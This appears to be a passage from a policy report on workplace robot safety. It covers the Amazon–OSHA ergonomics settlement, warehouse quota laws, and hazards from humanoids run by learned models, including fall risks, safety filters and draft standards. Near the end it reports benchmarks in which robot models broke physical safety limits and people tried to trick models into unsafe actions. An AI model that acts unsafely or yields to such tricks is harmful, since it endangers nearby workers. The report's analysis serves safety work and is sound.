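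In a fact sheet for fulfilment centres, the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (2024) still recommends using ergonomic analysis to set a "reasonable pace of work", but employers are not required to do so.

### The federal settlement

In 2022 federal prosecutors in New York referred several Amazon warehouses to OSHA over hazards that included the company's "required pace of work", according to Good Morning America. OSHA later issued ergonomic citations at ten sites. When the agency announced some of them in January 2023, its head, Doug Parker, said Amazon had created processes "designed for speed", according to WorkCompCentral's *OSHA Hits Amazon With Sweep of Inspections, Citations*.

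Trials were due to start in January 2025. A judge had allowed OSHA to seek changes across the country, but the agency risked losing, as Washington state had. The two sides settled in December 2024.

OSHA withdrew the citations at nine of the ten sites. Amazon accepted the one at a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, which concerned back strain among workers who moved televisions. The agreement classes this as a "low gravity serious" violation but raises its penalty from $15,625 to $145,000, about 93 percent of the original $156,250 total for the ten ergonomic citations.

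The company-wide part of the agreement covers most types of Amazon warehouse under federal OSHA's jurisdiction. Each site must have someone responsible for ergonomics, train new workers, assess the risks of its jobs every year, and introduce feasible measures that materially reduce those risks. Amazon and OSHA meet twice a year to discuss injury trends, and OSHA may inspect the ten cited sites without a warrant to check compliance.

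The US Department of Labor presented this as a way to protect several hundred thousand workers. Amazon said it contained no "directive to adopt new safety controls". Both descriptions are defensible. Most of the clauses require Amazon to "continue" something it said it was already doing, but OSHA can now enforce those practices.

The agreement does not limit the pace of work. Its definition of ergonomic hazards includes repeating similar tasks, and a site must update its risk assessment when a change to a job increases the risk. Raising the expected pick rate could count as such a change, but Amazon makes the assessment, and an updated assessment does not require the company to restore the old rate. The agreement also lists adding robots among Amazon's efforts to reduce repetitive work, even though the independent studies found more strain injuries at robotic sites.

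In return, OSHA accepted limits on how it handles workers' complaints about ergonomic hazards. It must normally email Amazon first and give the company two weeks to describe its assessments and fixes. If the reply satisfies OSHA, the agency will not inspect the site or issue a citation over the complaint. OSHA can skip this step for deaths, hospital admissions, amputations, imminent danger or possible retaliation, but a shoulder injury that gets worse over six months is unlikely to qualify.

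When it settled, Amazon reported that its US rate of recordable musculoskeletal disorders had fallen by 27 percent since 2019. In its latest safety update, it reported a 43 percent fall by 2025. If the two figures cover the same operations, the rate dropped by another 22 percent in about two years. The settlement may have helped, but the rate was already falling, and Amazon was mostly continuing its existing programme. The agreement is due to end in mid-December 2026 unless both sides extend it for a third year.

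The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York continued a separate investigation after the settlement. It covers work rates and whether Amazon reported injuries properly, according to the office's *SDNY Amazon Warehouse Investigation*. The office had released no findings by July 2024.

### Quota laws

Several states have passed laws about warehouse quotas, and regulators can enforce these laws without proving that the pace of work injured anyone. California's law, which took effect in 2022, requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota to workers in writing. It also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking legally required breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules.

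Washington's law, in force since July 2024, also requires employers to disclose quotas. The quotas must leave time for breaks, the bathroom, and fetching tools and safety equipment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. New York and Minnesota have similar laws. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate a warehouse if its injury rate is at least 30 percent above the industry average.

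These laws protect workers' time away from the task more than they limit how fast they work. Suppose a picker has to handle 350 items an hour for nine hours, or 3,150 in a shift. If the law requires the employer to allow another 15 minutes for using the bathroom and fetching equipment, the quota falls by about 88 items. The picker still has to handle one item roughly every ten seconds while at the station. The new total of 3,062 is also far above the 1,940 that the Elderwand team proposed.

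The ban on quotas that conflict with safety rules could in principle do more. But no safety rule sets a maximum pick rate, so a regulator relying on the ban would probably have to prove much the same things that L&I failed to prove.

Disclosure requirements are also hard to apply to a relative target, such as Amazon's rule that flags the slowest 5 percent of workers. An employer can explain the rule in writing but cannot tell a worker at the start of a shift how many items will be enough to avoid being flagged.

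Even so, the quota laws have produced a much larger fine than the injury cases. It is easier to prove that an employer failed to give workers a document than to prove what caused a worker's shoulder pain. California issued Amazon two citations in May 2024 and fined it $5.9 million, about 40 times the penalty in the federal settlement.

There is little evidence yet on whether the laws reduce injuries. Amazon's injury rate has fallen since California's law took effect, but the company reports declines across the country, including in states without such laws. A fair test would compare injury rates at similar warehouses in states with and without a quota law, before and after the law took effect. For New York, NELP's *Fighting for Safe Work* (2023) offers a possible baseline. In 2022, before the state's law could have had much effect, Amazon had 7.8 injuries that led to missed work or a job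 transfer for every 100 workers, compared with 5.6 at UPS and 4.7 at Walmart.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had introduced a federal bill on warehouse quotas by mid-2024, but federal law still sets no limit on work rates.

### The New York investigation

New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act of 2022 covers quotas, and its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024 goes further by requiring large warehouses to run a programme to reduce strain injuries. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). In early November the department opened an investigation into JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers.

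Workers there say Amazon has sidestepped the first law and ignored the second, according to Open Society Foundations' *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation* (2026). One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly took items from a metal shelf until one morning he could not open his hand. He could not work for nearly a year and a half. The workers' claims remain allegations, since the foundation funds the union's campaign and the state has not announced any findings.

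New York's investigators can start with simpler questions than those in the Kent case, such as whether Amazon gave workers written quotas and assessed the jobs as the 2024 law requires. If it did neither, the state could act without proving what injured Bzezi's hand. If Amazon has the documents and the dispute is over whether its pace is safe, the state may need evidence linking specific jobs and speeds to injuries, which L&I lacked.

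## Humanoids and robots run by learned models

The robots in the accidents described so far followed programs and maps that people had prepared. An embodied AI agent is a robot that instead gets its actions from a learned general-purpose model. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements for the arms and hands. Some are humanoids, which usually walk on two legs and must keep their balance. Few of the robots counted in Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) are embodied AI agents, but several of the assumptions behind fences, interlocks and emergency stops hold less well for these robots.

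### What humanoids could do by late 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable of its type. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Apollo 2 humanoids moved loose metal brackets into containers on production lines in Hungary and Germany. They succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands.

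The trial is a proof of concept. The companies did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese financial outlet 科创板日报 pointed out. The number of attempts matters because a small sample leaves the true success rate uncertain. If the robots succeeded 48 times out of 50, their true success rate could be from about 86 to 99 percent. With 960 successes out of 1,000, it would be between about 95 and 97 percent.

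A success rate also doesn't measure danger. A robot can drop a bracket harmlessly, or place one perfectly while its elbow passes close to someone's head. Failures affect safety mainly because a worker may have to come and fix them. If a robot tried to place a bracket every 30 seconds, a 4 percent failure rate would mean about 38 failures in an eight-hour shift. The robot might recover from most of these by itself, but if a worker had to step in for one in ten, they would be clearing a small fault about four times a shift. Many of the workers in Layne's count died while doing this kind of task.

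General-purpose language models can now also control humanoids, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the second-best in 43.

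GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The conveyor task counts as a success if the part is fully seated and the hand is open. Like the palletisers in the earlier accidents, a robot guided only by this criterion would have nothing to make it avoid a person.

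### People near humanoids

Little has been published about how factories keep workers away from humanoids. Gasgoo's account of the Mercedes trial mentions that the new model improves safety around people and obstacles, but does not describe any fence, scanner or marked zone.

In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid for work close to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called it a milestone for the industry, which suggests that earlier humanoids generally had to be kept apart from workers. The new robot has hardly had time to build a safety record, so the description isn't evidence of a good one.

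There appears to be no published case of a humanoid injuring someone at a working site. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because few are in use and many of those are in trials where engineers watch them closely. The coding problems that hide other robot injuries could also hide injuries from humanoids.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious public allegations about the danger of a humanoid come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, who sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him that September, days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

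Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the claim concerns tests of the Figure 02 model. *The Perils of Accelerationism*, an AI-written summary of the complaint from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, reports that he estimated the robot could exert more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

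To check the estimate, an engineer would need to know the force in newtons, the speed of the arm and the shape of the part that hit the gauge. If the estimate is right, Figure's robots could break a skull, but so could many ordinary industrial robots, which work behind fences for that reason. It matters more whether anything reliably kept Figure's robots to a much lower force, such as ISO's 65 newtons for the face, when people were within reach.

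Gruendel's allegations about the company's plans therefore matter more than the force tests. He says Figure dismissed several of his concerns and his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also alleges that Figure cut back a "product safety roadmap" around the time it was raising money, and that this may have misled investors. The funding round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

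Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The timing looks bad for the company but doesn't prove why it fired him. The two versions of the safety plan and any performance reviews written before his complaints would be better evidence for either side. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling or a settlement. A court could decide why Figure fired Gruendel without deciding how dangerous its robots were.

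### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most of the protective devices in this report work by stopping the machine. Interlocks, light curtains and emergency stops depend on a robot being safer once it has stopped moving, and lockout depends on it being safest with no power at all. This is nearly always true of a robot arm bolted to the floor, although an arm can stop with someone pinned under it.

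A humanoid must keep its motors running to stay upright, so if someone cuts the power, it can fall on them. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, which is helping to write the new international standard, identifies this reliance on continuous control as a challenge that fixed robots do not pose.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Treat a robot as a stiff rod 1.7 metres tall and 70 kilograms in weight, tipping over from its feet. The speed of its top when it reaches the floor is:

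v = √(3 × g × height) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

That is about 25 kilometres an hour. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds and releases roughly 580 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules that the chest absorbs at ISO's limit for a brief blow in the earlier example. Much of that energy would go into the floor, but a small part of it would be enough to badly hurt a person underneath.

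The fall also increases the distance people must keep. Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to cut the power. The worker covers about 2.1 metres before the robot lands, and the robot reaches 1.7 metres along the floor. With the same 0.2-metre margin, the safe distance is about 4 metres, compared with 1.09 metres for the fixed arm moving at 1 metre per second. A real humanoid's knees would probably fold, which would shorten its reach, but a box in its outstretched arms would lengthen it.

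A humanoid can avoid falling when its power is cut by kneeling or sitting first, but only if its balance software still works. People press an emergency stop because something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in that software. Because a safe stop depends on the balance software, that software becomes a safety function. If every fall were dangerous, a humanoid that fell once every 1,000 hours would fail 1,000 times as often as performance level d allows.

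Maintenance also needs a different procedure. A technician would have to seat the robot, lay it down or hang it from a hoist before locking off its power. A standing robot, like the counterweight that may have injured the technician at Tesla, has stored energy, which it would release if it fell.

### Jobs and software that keep changing

ISO 10218 requires judging the whole application, which is practical when an arm repeats one job. The simulated robot in the Artificial Analysis test poured water from a kettle, moved chess pieces and carried boxes, and its hands took a different path in each scene. An installer can't measure the contact force at the most likely points of impact without knowing where the robot will reach.

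A company can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the robot only one job. The humanoids at Mercedes sorted brackets, and an engineer could assess that job almost as thoroughly as an ordinary one by marking the bins, the containers and the space around them. But the company is then using a general-purpose machine for a single purpose. Managers will probably want to add jobs, and each new one needs its own assessment, even if instructing the robot takes only a sentence.

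Software updates are harder to deal with because they can change the robot's behaviour in a job that has already passed. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of trials. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent and was the first model to tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

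A higher average success rate is good for a factory's output, but the average can double while the robot gets worse at one task or starts to reach across a space it used to avoid. XDOF's staff also record collisions in each trial. Managers deciding whether to install an update would learn more from comparing collision counts before and after it than from the success rates.

The updates also come fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that nine of the ten best systems in an index of robot-control models had come out within the previous three months. If that pace continued, a plant that spent six months approving a model would probably finish with one that had already dropped out of the top ten. Keeping the old model would be cautious, but the plant would give up a large improvement. A more capable robot might also drop fewer parts for people to pick up.

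An update can also change the speed of the work. Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 carries out tasks 20 to 30 percent faster than earlier models. At a plant like Ajin's, a supervisor would have had to raise a speed setting to get that increase, but here it comes with the software. A separate speed cap would keep the arm within its approved limit, but it would not protect a worker further down the line who has to fit parts as fast as the robot supplies them.

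### The draft standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover machines that can fall over. According to a proposal published by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. Prather similarly argued in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides for the standards body ASTM, that the existing rules were written for static, isolated machines.

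The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft by June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Work on adopting it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. By June 2026 it was a committee draft that national experts were reviewing and could still change substantially, so employers can't yet rely on it as a finished standard.

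The draft's scope, which ISO has published, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This is the right starting point because it treats loss of power as a source of danger. The draft addresses significant hazards from intended use and from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Part 1 applies to the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover its installation in a particular workplace. If the two parts come out years apart, a company could buy a humanoid that meets Part 1 but have no agreed method for judging the safety of the job it gives the robot.

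The standard's scope is limited to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, so it would not cover the homes where Figure wants to sell its robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. That exclusion could matter during training, because robots often learn a task from a person who operates them remotely and performs it hundreds of times, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. If the operator also steers the robot's walking, the standard might apply only once the model takes over, even though the robot could also fall on someone during those training sessions.

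### A safety controller beneath the model

Engineers have three main ways to limit a robot run by a learned model. The most familiar is to put a separate safety controller between the model and the motors. The model can send any movement command, but the controller enforces a maximum speed, a boundary or a minimum distance from people, using sensors and circuits with a rated performance level. These limits don't depend on how the model chooses movements, so updating the model doesn't change them.

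This arrangement suits how language models work best with robots. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. The point where the model passes commands to the controller is a natural place to check them. A learned controller still needs a rated limit beneath it, as much as the language model does, because it isn't automatically a safety device.

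Large suppliers have started to build such systems. *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* (Wang, 2026) describes the chip maker's move into this market. For a fixed arm, the performance level gives buyers a failure rate. No comparable test result appears to be public for a whole humanoid, including its balance. A scanner rated at performance level d does little good if it can respond to a person only by cutting the power, which makes the robot fall.

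Designers could avoid this problem by putting the humanoid's upper body on a wide, heavy base that stays upright without power. Cutting the power would then be a safe way to stop the robot again. Makers of legged robots would object that it could no longer climb stairs or step over a hose. That is a fair objection for a building site, but a weak one for most factories, where the floor is flat.

Another objection is that the controller will slow the robot down needlessly, as a scanner can with an ordinary arm, but it could also let the robot move faster where nobody is present. More seriously, limits on speed and distance address only some of the dangers. A robot could stay within every limit while putting a kettle of boiling water where a worker was about to reach.

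### Filters that change unsafe motions

A motion filter checks each command and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the robot is in a safe state and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows a command *u* in state *x* only if:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach the edge of danger, but only more and more slowly.

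Suppose the robot's hand must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person, so that *h* is the gap minus 0.2 metres, and α is 2 per second. When the gap is 0.5 metres, *h* is 0.3 metres and the gap may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. At 0.3 metres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres the gap may not shrink at all. If the model's command would close the gap more slowly than the limit, the filter does not change it.

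Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, tested a filter of this type on a vision-language-action model called π0.5. The filter builds its map of safe space from camera data while the robot is running. It covers the whole arm and anything the hand is holding, which would matter for accidents like the one in Texas where a vehicle's load hit a worker. In simulated tasks with obstacles, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the robot also completed more tasks.

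The filter prevented almost nine-tenths of the collisions, a large improvement for an add-on that requires no retraining, but the robot still hit something in 8.8 percent of runs. If each run lasted a minute, that would be about five collisions per hour of running. The comparison with level d is harsh because the test's designers deliberately put obstacles in the robot's way, and most of the collisions might be harmless. Even so, the remaining rate is far too high for the filter to be a person's only protection.

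A filter with a mathematical guarantee can still let collisions through, because the guarantee holds only if the filter has accurate information about where the obstacles are and how the robot will respond to a command. If a camera misses a hand behind a box, for example, the filter can treat a path that hits the hand as safe. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their system on a real arm while people interfered with its work. This is a more realistic test than fixed obstacles, though a demonstration can't establish a failure rate.

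Another difficulty is that the filter may be unable to satisfy the condition when a person is moving. In the example above, suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second when the gap is 0.5 metres. The filter allows the gap to shrink at no more than 0.6 metres per second, so it has to make the hand retreat at at least 1 metre per second. If the arm can't move that fast, no command satisfies the condition. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, for example in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026).

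Unlike a fixed arm, a humanoid that pulls its arm back quickly has to shift its weight or take a step to avoid falling, and somebody may be standing behind it. Its filter would need one condition for keeping clear of people and another for staying balanced, and the two could sometimes conflict. A result from an arm on a stable base is therefore not evidence that a humanoid would do as well.

Proponents usually reply that filters are still worth having because they are easy to add. *VLSA* (2025) presents one as a plug-in layer, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive. That is a good argument for using a filter above a rated safety controller, because the filter would steer the arm around people most of the time and the controller would have to intervene less often.

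### Safety rules inside the model

Developers can also train the model to recognise danger and refuse unsafe actions. A model trained this way might recognise that a kettle is hot or that a pressurised can shouldn't be crushed, hazards that a speed limit doesn't take into account. The robots at Robbinsville had no such information about what was on their shelves.

Google DeepMind tests this knowledge with a set of benchmarks called ASIMOV-2.0. They cover the risk of injury in written scenarios, danger that develops in a video, and physical limits such as how much a particular robot may lift. The developers based scenarios on real injury data, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every major model tested in 2025 broke the physical limits at least 30 percent of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, the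 physics and the images together.

Those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind the current ones, so the figure is probably out of date. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the benchmarks, reports that training models to reason about safety gave the best results up to then on keeping to the limits. But it found that gaps remained, and treated the reliability grades in ISO 13849-1 as something AI systems might meet in future.

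In November 2026 Google DeepMind added a test of whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). At that rate, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker can usually try again. The test is useful because anyone in the building could give instructions to a robot that takes them by voice. But it concerns deliberate misuse, and no one was trying to trick a machine in any of the deaths described in this report, which began with a blocked sensor, an unlocked gate or a strip of plastic.

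A rule learned in training can also fail together with the behaviour it is supposed to restrain, because both are in the same model. If a model doesn't detect a worker kneeling beside a pallet, it will neither plan around the worker nor apply its rule about not hitting people. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a layered approach in which the system triggers low-level protections such as collision avoidance "when needed". If the model controls when they are triggered, a single error could defeat several layers at once, so the lower layers should run all the time.

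*ARC* makes the related point that Google DeepMind's newer tests of complete tasks do not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A model could score perfectly on carrying hot liquids and still need a ban on carrying them past a workbench where people often step back without looking. Someone who knows the building has to set that limit and check it again whenever the bench is moved.
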